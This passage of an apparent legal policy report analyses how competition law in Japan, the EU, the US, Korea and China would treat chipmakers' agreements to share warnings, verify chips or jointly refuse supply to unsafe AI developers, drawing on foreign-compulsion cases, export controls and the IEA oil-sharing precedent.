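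Japan's most relevant new guidance came out in November 2025, after companies complained to the government that vague fears of a cartel case made their lawyers discourage talks with other firms. The JFTC, METI and the transport ministry published 15 hypothetical cases about information exchange, joint activities and mergers (METI, *Casebook on Economic Security and the Antimonopoly Act Released*, 2025). The ministries supplied the facts of each case, and the JFTC gave its view.

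Four of the cases in the casebook bear on a chip agreement:

| Case | The JFTC's view | Use for chip firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms share the fact that a foreign company has proposed a takeover or partnership | Normally no problem | Some support for Agreement A |
| Firms discuss which technologies must not leak abroad | Normally no problem, but jointly fixing the content or level of technology could be a cartel | Early talks on Agreements A and B |
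| In a supply emergency, firms follow an allocation set by a ministry | Normally no problem while the shortage is serious, if they stop when it ends | A poor fit for Agreement C |
| After joint research ends, a partner may not work with others on the same subject for a reasonable time | Normally no problem if needed to prevent a breach of trust or settle who owns the results | Protects research for Agreement B |

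The JFTC also said that standards, including voluntary safety rules, often do not restrict competition. But it lists customers, sales channels, prices and quantities as sensitive subjects. Firms may exchange such information if it is reasonably necessary for their joint project and they keep it from other staff, for example by using a clean team.

The casebook offers firms limited protection. Yagami and Annen (2026), lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, point out that it rests on existing guidelines and contains no new interpretation of the Act. Most of its information-sharing cases refer to the green guidelines, so the JFTC already applies their approach outside environmental policy. The casebook also warns firms to check foreign competition law.

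None of the 15 cases concerns AI safety, and the emphasis on economic security could work against Agreement C. In July 2026 the JFTC proposed merger guidelines that would count more stable supply as a benefit to competition, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control compliance. A joint refusal to supply would make supply less stable for the customers it affected.

### Statutes that exempt defined agreements

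Japan has often used special statutes to exempt cartels from competition law. In 1966 it had more than 1,000 exempt cartels. Most of those exemptions no longer exist, but some remain, including one for airlines.

The Export and Import Transactions Act still allows exporters to agree on the price, quantity or quality of goods for a particular destination if they notify METI and the agreement is not likely to harm buyers there. Tokyo Electron and its Japanese rivals would struggle to use it to limit exports together, because the purpose of Agreement C is to harm certain buyers.

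A better template is the 2020 law for regional banks and bus companies. It followed a merger of banks in Nagasaki that the JFTC took more than two years to clear. The law exempts mergers in both industries, and lets bus companies coordinate routes, timetables and fares. The companies apply to the responsible minister, who consults the JFTC before deciding. They must show that falling demand threatens an essential service, that cooperation will help maintain it, and that users will not face unfair price rises. In 2021 five bus operators in Kumamoto became the first to coordinate routes under the law. The government is supposed to abolish the law within ten years of its start in November 2020.

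A Japanese AI exemption could copy this structure, with a narrow description of the conduct, an application, a role for the JFTC, continuing supervision and an expiry date. It should state expressly that the Antimonopoly Act does not apply to approved conduct, which would avoid the dispute that Korea's shipping lines faced. But it would need a different economic test, since chip suppliers are not struggling to survive.

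The drafters would have to change two other features. First, METI would be the obvious ministry to approve chip agreements, but it also subsidises the industry, including Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry that hopes to compete with TSMC. An approval would be more credible to customers and foreign authorities if it required the JFTC's consent instead of only consultation. Second, Japanese exemption statutes usually do not protect unfair trade practices, which include joint refusals to deal. A law copied from the usual wording might therefore cover Agreements A and B but not the central part of Agreement C.

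### Agreements A, B and C in Japan

**Agreement A** can probably go ahead without a new statute. Tokyo Electron rarely deals with AI developers, but it can notice unusual activity at factories. For example, a trading company might order spare parts for coating machines that Tokyo Electron sold to a different factory, then ask Screen for parts for cleaning machines at the same address. An independent monitor could connect the two orders without telling either firm what the other charged or how many machines it had installed. Since the JFTC treats customer information as sensitive, the firms should use clean teams and decide separately whether to fill the orders. They should also consult the JFTC before starting, because sharing a suspicion about a customer goes beyond the takeover example in the casebook.

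**Agreement B** is probably lawful as an open, voluntary safety standard. Wakui (2002) notes that standards help users combine products from different firms, and a shared location check would likewise let the same servers check chips from any maker. Rapidus and small designers should be able to join on the same terms as TSMC. If members refuse to make or package chips without the check, the toy-gun test applies, and they would need evidence that the check reduces diversion and that a voluntary version would not be enough. A formal consultation would be worthwhile for this version, and publication would do little harm.

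**Agreement C** would very probably break the Act, because it limits quantities and customers and its members could control the supply of advanced chips. The public-interest exception gives them a better argument than the *Wouters* reasoning does in Europe. But they would have to persuade a court to accept the exception for the first time, and for a joint refusal that covered most of the world's supply. A short refusal aimed at one developer would have a better chance if the members had strong evidence of danger and treated their own affiliates equally. The JFTC's tolerance of emergency allocation would not help much, because it concerns sharing out goods that are already scarce, and Agreement C would create the scarcity.

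If Tokyo Electron or Ajinomoto refused a customer on its own, it could still face questions about private monopolization, because both are strong in their markets. As in the Netherlands, export licences would be a safer way to restrict sales to customers abroad, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023. To block sales to a dangerous project inside Japan, METI would probably need a new law.

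## When one government permits or orders what another forbids

If Taiwan, Korea and Japan had cleared an agreement and Samsung then faced a case over it in Brussels or California, its lawyers would naturally argue that other governments had approved it. Courts in the EU, the United States and South Korea have each rejected versions of that argument because the other government had only permitted the conduct. A government order is a stronger defence, because a firm that had to obey did not choose to restrict competition.

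### Permission is no defence

The EU case concerned wood pulp, the raw material for paper. In 1984 the European Commission found that American, Canadian and Finnish producers had coordinated the prices they announced to European customers each quarter, affecting two-thirds of shipments. Several of the American producers belonged to an export association called KEA. They argued that the Commission was interfering with American export policy, because the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts such associations from American antitrust law.

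In *Ahlström v Commission* (1988), usually called *Wood Pulp*, producers argued before the European Court of Justice that when two states give a firm contradictory orders, international law obliges both to apply their laws with moderation. The court did not decide whether such a rule exists, because it found no contradiction. The US Webb-Pomerene Act allows export cartels but does not require anyone to form one, so the producers could have obeyed both laws by setting their prices separately.

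Some Canadian producers appealed to comity, the practice of a court or authority giving weight to another country's interests before applying its own law. The judges treated this as another objection to the EU's jurisdiction, which they had already upheld. They also noted that the American authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

The US bill, S. 5105, also does not require anyone to cooperate. Even if it protected Agreement C, the joint supply limit, in the United States, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could obey both American and European law by not signing. A US government protest might make the Commission more cautious, but US law would still only permit the agreement, not require it.

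The judges annulled the decision against the association, KEA, because they could not distinguish its price recommendations from its members' own agreements, and it had played no separate part in carrying out those agreements. The monitor in Agreement A, the warning exchange, could not expect the same result, because it would compare the reports and send the alerts itself.

The US Supreme Court ruled the same way against British firms in *Hartford Fire Ins. Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs had sued American insurers and London reinsurers, which sell insurance to insurance companies, alleging a conspiracy to force other American insurers to change their standard liability policies. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2023) explains that the London firms allegedly drove certain environmental policies off the market by refusing to reinsure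 them. Under Agreement C, suppliers abroad would similarly withhold chips that American firms need until those firms changed their behaviour.

The London firms replied that British law allowed what they had done. The justices held, five to four, that this did not create a "true conflict" between the two countries' laws, because the firms did not claim that British law required the conduct or that they were otherwise unable to obey both countries' laws.

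The four dissenters would have weighed the two countries' interests and dismissed the claims against the reinsurers. The Ninth Circuit had developed this kind of weighing, using seven factors, in *Timberlane* (1976), but it has since lost support. In *Empagran*, the vitamin cartel case, the Supreme Court called case-by-case weighing too complex to work, and in 2018 the American Law Institute dropped it from its Restatement, an influential summary of the law. Some lower courts still weigh interests once they have found a true conflict. The court in the California DRAM suit might therefore consider comity if a Korean law had ordered Samsung and SK Hynix's conduct, but probably not if the law had merely allowed it.

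South Korea's Supreme Court considered this question in its 2014 rulings on fuel surcharges for air cargo. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (2010) had fined 19 airlines a total of 119.5 billion won over agreements on cargo leaving Korea and arriving from Hong Kong, Europe and Japan. All Nippon Airways challenged its penalty for the route from Japan. Japan's transport ministry had approved the surcharges, and Japanese aviation law exempts approved agreements between airlines from the Antimonopoly Act.

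The Korean judges accepted that their law might sometimes have to give way, but only if Korean and foreign law conflict so badly that the firm has no lawful choice, and the case for respecting the foreign law is markedly stronger than the case for applying Korean law. Judges should consider the effect on the Korean market, how far the foreign government was involved, how sharply the laws conflict, and the harm to the firm and to the foreign government's legitimate interests.

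All Nippon Airways failed this test. The Japanese exemption did not cover agreements that substantially restrained competition, so the judges saw no real conflict between the two laws. The Japanese government had also done little more than approve an application. The same reasoning could count against TSMC. The Taiwan Fair Trade Commission might examine Agreement B, the common verification standard, far more closely than the Japanese ministry examined the surcharges, but TSMC would still have chosen to apply for approval.

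### Orders and sovereign compulsion

Sovereign compulsion is the defence that a firm had no choice because a government ordered its conduct. In the American precedent closest to a chip agreement, decided in 1970, several oil companies refused to supply Interamerican Refining with Venezuelan crude oil to process in New Jersey. They showed that the Venezuelan government had forbidden sales that would reach Interamerican. A federal court in Delaware held that this was a complete defence.

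A government's order can be a defence only if it covers the conduct the plaintiff complains about. During the Second World War, the Canadian government made a subsidiary of Union Carbide its exclusive agent for buying and allocating vanadium, a metal used in steel. A rival, Continental Ore, claimed that the subsidiary had used this position to shut it out of Canada. In 1962 the US Supreme Court refused to treat the appointment as a defence, because there was no evidence that the Canadian government had ordered the exclusion or even approved it. If Taiwan's government ordered chipmakers to stop supplying "unsafe" AI developers but left them to choose the developers together, an American court would probably treat those choices as the chipmakers' own.

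In the longest American dispute about compulsion, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices. According to *Vitamin C and Comity*, the manufacturers did not deny it but argued that Chinese law required them to coordinate. China's commerce ministry supported them in court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) notes that this was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account, and in 2013 a jury found for the buyers.

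In 2016 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the judgment in *In Re: Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation*. It held that the defendants could not obey both Chinese and American law, relying on the ministry's formal statement that Chinese law required them to set prices and reduce quantities. In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the appeals court had treated this statement as binding when it should have given it only respectful consideration. One reason to doubt the statement was that China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped controlling vitamin C exports at the end of 2001.

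In 2021 the appeals court reconsidered the case and dismissed it by two votes to one, according to A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Takes A Second Look At Chinese Vitamin C Price-fixing Case* (2021). The buyers lost the $148 million judgment they had won earlier. JD Supra's *Second Circuit—Once Again—Overturns on Comity Grounds Multi-Million Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* adds that the judges did not require the manufacturers to show that they risked punishment in China for disobeying.

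A writer on the Transnational Litigation Blog, who clerked at the Supreme Court when it decided *Hartford Fire*, thinks the appeals court misread that case. He argues that American courts should excuse a firm only if it probably faced severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. He says the vitamin C manufacturers showed neither. The American enforcement agencies were similarly strict in their 2017 international guidelines, accepting the defence only if refusal would have brought severe penalties and the firm could carry out the ordered conduct entirely within the ordering country. Under that rule, an order from Taipei might excuse what TSMC's managers do in Taiwan but not what they do in Arizona.

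TSMC should prepare for the stricter version, because the New York ruling does not bind courts in California, and the defendants who won there still went through a jury trial and more than 15 years of litigation.

The leading EU case is *Ladbroke* (1997), which concerned betting on French horse races. French law reserved off-course pool betting for a body owned by the racing companies, and the British bookmaker Ladbroke complained to the Commission. The Court of Justice held that the competition rules apply only to what firms do on their own initiative. Firms are not responsible if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes all room for competition, but if the law leaves some room, they must not restrict competition any further.

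*Ladbroke* and *CIF*, the Italian match-consortium case, both concerned a member state's law. Under *CIF*, authorities must disregard a national law that conflicts with EU law, because EU law has primacy over member states' laws. It has no such primacy over Taiwanese or American law, so the *CIF* rule cannot simply be applied to an order from outside the EU.

The Court of Justice has not clearly settled how far a foreign government's order protects a company that breaks EU competition law by obeying it. It did not need to in *Wood Pulp*, because no government had ordered the conduct. In the EU's air-cargo case, airlines blamed rules in places such as Hong Kong, but the Commission answered that those rules had not required them to collude.

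There are reasonable arguments for and against excusing a firm that follows a foreign order. A firm that cannot refuse an order has not acted on its own initiative, whichever government gave it. But if every foreign order excused a cartel, a foreign government could raise European prices by telling its exporters to collude. The Commission would probably respect a narrow security order from Taipei or Seoul and resist one that mainly benefited the chip industry. ASML and TSMC cannot count on either response, and courts in Japan and Taiwan do not appear to have settled the question.

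### How governments already direct the chipmakers

The chipmakers already live under government orders, mostly in the form of export controls, which require a licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. The United States can apply its controls to chips that no American company has made or handled, under what it calls foreign direct product rules. A lawyer at TSMC or SK Hynix has to answer three questions:

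1. Is the product on the covered list? Advanced accelerators are, and so is HBM since December 2024.
2. Did the maker use listed American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment is a product of such technology?
3. Is the product going to a covered country or company?

If all three answers are yes, the maker needs an American licence. The second answer is nearly always yes for advanced chips, because the Asian makers depend on American machines (Liu 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). The third can depend on a single customer. Foundries need a licence to send chips to certain Chinese developers on a US blacklist, or to anyone acting for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

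The United States also controls what foreign firms may bring into their own Chinese factories. In 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their plants in China. The Commerce Department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade their technology. It later began approving shipments a year at a time. Liu cites estimates by the research firm Bernstein that SK Hynix makes about 35% of its DRAM and 37% of its NAND, the memory used for storage, in China, and that Samsung makes about 30% of its NAND there.

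The Dutch government has never granted ASML a licence to ship EUV machines to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed Dutch licences for the most advanced machines of the previous generation. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The American rules also covered two older ASML models that the Dutch did not yet control. In September 2024 the Dutch government added those models to its own list, so ASML now applies to The Hague for them instead of Washington. That December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American product rules to more chipmaking tools but left out exports from the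 Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. This kind of coordination spares a firm from having to satisfy two governments over the same machine.

The newest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and builds on a presumption that the Bureau introduced in 2025. A foundry has to presume that a processor is a controlled AI chip if it is made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything newer and meets certain transistor counts. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes three ways to overcome the 2025 presumption: the designer could have American approval or authorization, the foundry could vouch for the finished chip, or an approved packaging company could do so.

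The new rule closes the last two routes for designers based in China and a range of other countries, or owned from there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those designers now generally need approval or authorization themselves. Foundries also need a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer has neither approval nor authorization. Companies based in Israel are among those that cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

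The same rule requires a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing capacity. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, a 2022 model. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to say, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. This resembles the vetting that Agreement A would organize privately, but each exporter checks its own customers and does not warn its competitors.

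Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that within days TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences, which they expected to get for consumer chips. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also holding some shipments to designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

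### Obeying a licence rule alone

If these reports are right, two competing foundries stopped supplying some of the same kinds of customer at about the same time. That does not make them a cartel, because the ban on cartels applies only if the firms agreed or coordinated in some way. The rule is enough to explain why they acted alike, since it took effect for both on the same day and each had its own legal duty to comply and its own penalty if it didn't.

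The legal position changes if the chipmakers discuss what to do. Suppose the Commerce Department tells Samsung that it may resume shipping a smartphone chip, but Samsung has promised TSMC that neither will resume before the other. Samsung is then refusing the customer because of the promise, so the American rule no longer protects it. Nor would the rule protect the two companies if they agreed to turn away every chip designer from a certain country when it allows sales to approved ones. They should not even compare lists of suspended customers, because each would learn which companies were looking for another foundry.

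The rule also leaves much to each foundry's judgement, such as what evidence of a designer's ownership is good enough. Competitors can easily end up settling such points together, especially at a trade association's compliance meeting. They can safely take their questions to the Bureau instead, which is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, but not their exchange of sensitive information while drafting the petition. An outside lawyer should therefore collect each firm's examples.

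An informal request, such as a Korean ministry's administrative guidance, is riskier to follow than a formal rule. In April 2023, while China was reviewing the security of Micron's products, the Financial Times reported that the United States had asked South Korea to urge its chipmakers not to replace the lost supply if China banned Micron. Samsung and SK Hynix could each have lawfully decided alone not to expand their Chinese sales, but they could not have defended a joint decision by arguing that a government had compelled it.

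### Opposite commands from China

A licence rule is harder to obey when another government objects to it. China has adopted several laws under which it can punish a firm for obeying an American law. Some are blocking laws, which forbid firms to obey certain foreign laws or orders.

| Chinese law | Whom it targets | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Anyone who carries out, or helps to carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations | Lawsuits by those harmed; frozen assets and bans on dealings |
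| Commerce ministry's blocking rules (2021) | Firms that obey a foreign law after the ministry has ordered them not to | Warnings, fines and claims for compensation |
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Foreign firms that cut off Chinese companies against normal market principles | Bans on trade with China and investment there |
| Anti-Monopoly Law | Firms whose agreements or abuses restrict competition in China | Fines of 1–10% of the previous year's sales, and more in the gravest cases |

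TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix run factories in China through local subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries are Chinese companies, so Chinese orders bind them directly. ASML and Tokyo Electron make their machines elsewhere, but they have Chinese customers and service staff.

The Chinese commerce ministry's blocking rules let a firm apply for an exemption from an order not to comply with a foreign law. The firm must explain why it needs the exemption and how broad it should be. The ministry can therefore let a firm obey Washington if disobeying would hurt China too.

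China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, can create a conflict without a blocking law. In 2020 it cleared Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of network equipment, on condition that Nvidia kept supplying accelerators to China on fair terms. From 2022, American export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best accelerators there. In September 2025 the authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the merger conditions and the Anti-Monopoly Law. It did not say which conduct it meant, but Nvidia could be penalized in China partly because it obeyed an American rule.

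A chipmaker in that position can at least argue that it had no choice. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix could not argue this under the narrower Agreement C, which is aimed only at developers that the Chinese government controls. The agreement would expose them to the unreliable entity list as well as the Anti-Monopoly Law.

### The limits of the EU Blocking Statute

The EU has its own blocking law, Regulation 2271/96 (the Blocking Statute), which forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex and lets them recover losses those laws cause. The annex lists only certain American measures against Cuba and Iran, so it covers neither American chip controls nor any Chinese law. ASML can therefore refuse a Chinese customer in order to comply with those controls without breaking the Statute, but it also cannot cite the Statute to American officials as a reason for not complying.

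The Commission could add American chip controls to the annex, but it has little reason to, since the Dutch government restricts many of the same sales.

A case about Iran shows how the Statute works when it does apply. After the United States restored sanctions in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its turnover in the United States. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a European company must not comply with a listed law even if no American official has told it to. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. Before ordering the contract restored, a court must weigh the losses that the company would suffer, and should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for permission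 to comply, which Telekom Deutschland had not done.

### What counsel should do with two commands

Suppose SK Hynix applies for an American licence to sell HBM to a Chinese AI developer, and the Commerce Department refuses. China's commerce ministry then orders the company's subsidiary in Wuxi not to comply with American restrictions on that developer. Counsel could work through the problem in this order:

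1. Find out exactly whom each command binds and which products it covers. SK Hynix makes its HBM in Korea, while the Wuxi plant makes ordinary DRAM. If the American refusal covers only HBM, the subsidiary can go on selling DRAM to the developer while the parent withholds the HBM.

2. Check that each document is an order. If one government permits a sale and the other forbids it, the company should obey the prohibition. A minister's letter "encouraging" a sale is not an order, and neither is an approval that the company applied for.

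3. Look for conduct that satisfies both commands, even if it costs money. SK Hynix might offer the developer a type of memory that needs no licence, or postpone the whole contract if the Chinese order allows that.

4. Apply to both governments for relief, early and in writing. In Washington this means a licence or a period to wind down the contract, and in Beijing an exemption from the blocking order. The correspondence would be good evidence of good faith in an American court, and a European court would want to know whether the company had asked. The Korean government may also be able to settle the matter with the other two directly.

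5. Obtain the order in official form, with its legal basis and the penalty for disobeying. Compare it with what the same government has said elsewhere, because the vitamin C plaintiffs made good use of China's statement to the World Trade Organization.

6. Decide alone, and do no more than the order requires. SK Hynix should not ask Samsung how it plans to respond, however natural the question. If the two agreed on a common response, the company would have a cartel problem as well as a conflict between two governments.

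7. If the company still cannot obey both, compare what each government could do to it, starting with the personal risk to employees. The board should make the decision, limit it to the products in dispute, and review it whenever either rule changes.

SK Hynix makes about a third of its DRAM in China, so it has a strong reason to avoid a Chinese ban. But its Chinese plants need American licences for their equipment. If SK Hynix defied the US government to protect those plants, the Commerce Department could block the tools and spare parts that keep them running.

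## How authorities have cleared the same agreement together

A firm facing conflicting demands from two governments would have better options if the governments had consulted each other before either acted. Competition authorities often consult each other, mostly about cartel cases and mergers. Occasionally, authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have gone further and allowed the same cooperation between competitors. The closest precedents for the chipmakers are an oil-sharing scheme from the 1970s and transatlantic airline alliances.

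### The agreements between authorities

EUbusiness' *EU and UK agree to cooperate closely on competition matters* (2026) lists the EU's agreements with other countries. The table combines the relevant ones with those the United States and the Asian authorities have made among themselves.

| Parties | Year | Form |
|---|---|---|
| EU and United States | 1991 | Agreement, with a supplement in 1998 |
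| United States and Japan | 1999 | Agreement |
| EU and Japan | 2003 | Agreement |
| EU and South Korea | 2009 | Agreement |
| Japan and South Korea | 2014 | Memorandum between the two Fair Trade Commissions |
| United States and South Korea | 2015 | Memorandum between the competition authorities |
| Japan and Taiwan | 2015 | Memorandum between unofficial offices |
| EU and United Kingdom | 2026 | Agreement, signed in February |

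Most governments have no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so unofficial bodies sign agreements for both sides, as the American Institute in Taiwan does for the United States. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission, TSMC's home authority, takes part in the International Competition Network and the OECD's competition committee, where officials compare methods but do not share case files. Taiwan does not appear to have a published agreement on competition cases with either the United States or the EU. The Commission therefore seems to have the weakest formal links to the US and EU authorities, and TSMC may have to pass documents between them itself.

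These agreements use two forms of comity. Under **negative comity**, an authority considers another country's important interests when enforcing its own law, and may narrow or drop a case as a result. Under **positive comity**, an authority asks its counterpart abroad to act against conduct there that harms the requesting country's interests. In 1997, for example, the US Justice Department asked the European Commission to examine whether Air France was putting Sabre, an American flight-booking system, at a disadvantage against Amadeus, which Air France partly owned. The Commission opened a case, and in 2000 Air France accepted a code of conduct. Authorities have rarely made such formal requests.

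Neither kind of comity requires one authority to accept another's approval. If the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) cleared Agreement A, the warning exchange, it could ask the European Commission to consider Korea's interest in the exchange before fining Samsung. The European Commission would have to do so, but it could still impose the fine.

### What the EU–UK agreement allows

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026) contains the text of the newest agreement, which shows what authorities are currently willing to promise each other.

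An authority whose investigation is likely to affect the other side's important interests must notify its counterparts promptly after the first public step. Authorities with related cases may coordinate them, and any of them can stop coordinating at any time. Each must give "careful consideration" to the other side's important interests and make all reasonable efforts to accommodate them. They may exchange information, but they generally need a firm's written consent to share confidential papers it supplied.

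The agreement does not require either side to share information, and it does not change domestic law. It also leaves out positive comity, so neither side can formally ask the other to open a case (Mayer Brown, *Formalising The Familiar*, 2026). Either side can end the agreement with 60 days' notice.

The agreement's main weakness for the chipmakers is that it covers "enforcement activities", which it defines as investigations or proceedings. A confidential request for a guidance letter is probably neither, so the Commission would have no duty to tell the British authority about it. The two could still discuss the request, but only as far as their own laws allowed.

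The agreement improves on its predecessors in one respect, as the first of its kind to include the authorities of the EU's member states. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could therefore deal directly with the Dutch authority about ASML.

British ministers have been free to ratify the agreement since 10 June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cooperation on the Application of their Respective Competition Laws* (2026). It takes effect on the first day of the second month after the month in which the last side gives notice of approval. The CMA expected it to take effect in 2026, but if the last notice came in November, it would start on 1 January 2027.

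The practical gain may be small, because the authorities already work closely together. White & Case's *Bridging the Channel* describes same-day raids on fragrance and construction-chemical companies, and fines that both authorities announced on the same day for a cartel in the recycling of old cars. It adds that the authorities have not always reached the same result, even when they coordinated closely.

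### What firms can ask for

Chipmakers that want several authorities to discuss their agreement should offer each of them a waiver, a letter that lets it share the firm's confidential papers with named counterparts. The waiver should list the documents and their permitted uses. Samsung could let the KFTC, the Commission and the Japan Fair Trade Commission discuss the design of the warning exchange but not Samsung's customer list. SK Hynix and TSMC would each need to sign their own waivers.

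The firms can also time their requests so that the answers arrive together. To have every answer by 1 August 2027, they would need to file in Taiwan by 1 February, which allows for the longest possible review. A request for authorisation in Korea could wait until early June, and a formal consultation in Japan until early July. The European Commission has no deadline for issuing a guidance letter, so the firms should approach it first. If one authority asked for a change, the firms would have to tell the others, or they might end up with approvals for slightly different agreements.

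These steps reduce the risk of contradictory decisions but do not protect companies from private claims. Cooperation agreements do not bind the courts that hear claims for damages. Under these agreements, a claimant in the California memory lawsuit can still ask Samsung for its copies of what it told the authorities, if they are relevant to the case.

### Sharing oil in an emergency

In 1973 and 1974, during an embargo by Arab oil producers, consuming countries bid against each other for oil and its price more than tripled, according to *Status Of U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System* (1985), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Only the oil companies knew where the cargoes were, and they controlled much of the transport and refining. But they feared that coordinating would break competition law, so each handled the crisis alone,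 according to a history published by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

The main oil-consuming countries created the International Energy Agency (IEA) by treaty in November 1974. The treaty, whose text the University of Oregon hosts, committed its members to "a common emergency self-sufficiency in oil supplies". Each member had to keep emergency reserves and prepare to cut demand. If a crisis removed 7% or more of supply, a formula would determine how much oil each country had to give up or was entitled to receive.

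About 45 oil companies, which handled nearly two-thirds of the members' supply, agreed to help. Suppose the formula required Britain to give up a million barrels and entitled Italy to the same amount. A company with a tanker bound for Southampton could offer to send it to Genoa instead. Oil-company experts working at the IEA in Paris would match the offer with an Italian buyer, and the agency would approve the change. The experts remained employees of their companies but answered only to the IEA while they worked there.

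To a competition lawyer, this looked alarmingly like a cartel. Competitors would help decide who delivered oil where. The companies also reported imports, exports and stocks for the current month, the previous two and the next two.

#### The American defence

The oil companies delayed joining some of the early work until Washington and Brussels had dealt with the legal risk. In 1975 Congress gave them a defence against antitrust claims, now in the U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*. The conditions are strict:

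- The Attorney General must approve each agreement and each plan for carrying it out, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and can later revoke the approval for future conduct.
- No meeting can take place without a full-time federal employee in the room.
- The participants must keep a full record of every meeting, word for word where practicable, and of their other communications about the scheme.
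- Once a plan is in operation, the defence covers only actions that the plan specifies or reasonably contemplates.
- Companies can use the defence for sharing oil between countries only during an emergency that the President has declared. Each declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the President can renew it.

In return, the companies get more than S. 5105, the pending US bill, would give chipmakers. An oil company has to prove that it followed the rules, but the plaintiff has to prove that the company acted to injure competition. Under S. 5105, chipmakers would have to prove that safety was their exclusive purpose. Unlike S. 5105, the oil law also gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims if emergency action under an approved plan was the main cause of the breach.

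#### The European exemptions

In 1976 the Commission's director-general for competition, Mr Schlieder, wrote that the planned cooperation was not in itself incompatible with the competition rules, provided the companies met certain conditions. The companies relied on this "Schlieder letter" for several years, but by the early 1980s they doubted it would protect them if a member state or a private claimant took them to court.

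Several companies therefore applied for a formal exemption under what is now Article 101(3). The Commission granted a ten-year exemption, with conditions, on 12 December 1983 and extended it for another ten years in February 1994. European monitors attended the industry's advisory meetings alongside American monitors.

Like the Schlieder letter, a guidance letter might let the chipmakers start but not protect them enough once the stakes grew. The oil companies next applied for an exemption, which the chipmakers could not do because the EU stopped taking applications in 2004, at about the time the oil companies' extension ran out. The nearest substitute is a formal decision under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which firms cannot demand.

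#### How the monitoring worked

The IEA tested the scheme several times. The industry experts reported that American monitoring caused several delays in the 1980 test, and that such delays could have been damaging in a real emergency. They thought the 1983 test went better but still found the rules a burden. At daily managers' meetings, up to four American observers and a court reporter watched one or two American participants. Managers avoided calling short, unplanned meetings because an observer had to be present. American experts also had to stop work to write up their conversations in a daily log.

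The American officials replied that the law required them to understand and record what was going on. An executive from a major US oil company defended them, saying that the crowded rooms had made the observers seem more intrusive than they were. The FTC and the Justice Department, which monitored the scheme, should each have published at least six reports on it between January 1982 and mid-1985, but the FTC published four and the Justice Department five.

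Deciding what the defence covered was harder. Companies expected to reroute many cargoes on their own initiative after seeing which countries were short. They wanted protection for these ordinary trades too, because the IEA might have prompted them. Officials worried that companies would use the protection to break contracts and sell at higher prices, and that monitors could not check so many transactions. The government began drafting a more precise plan in 1979 and still had not finished it in 1985. Congress then allowed protection for such trades only if the government sent it the plan and it did not reject the plan within 90 days.

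Agreement A would raise the same question. If SK Hynix independently refuses a customer after receiving an alert, its lawyers will want the exemption to cover the refusal. An authority will want to know whether the alert caused the refusal and whether Samsung also refused the customer. The plan should specify in advance which individual responses it covers.

Congress also granted the defence for only two years at first. Although Congress renewed it repeatedly, the defence lapsed once for a short time, and its future was uncertain for longer periods. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, it nearly lapsed just when the companies might have needed it. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 removed the expiry date.

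#### How much the oil precedent proves

The IEA's members appear never to have triggered the full sharing formula, and have released stocks instead. In March 2026, after war closed the Strait of Hormuz, they agreed to release 400 million barrels, their sixth release and the largest so far, according to KIOS's *Countries agree to a historic release of stockpiled oil* (2026). Schuler's *IEA Moves to Accelerate Oil Reserve Releases as Hormuz Crisis Drags On* (2026) reports that in October they decided to speed up the release of about 100 million barrels.

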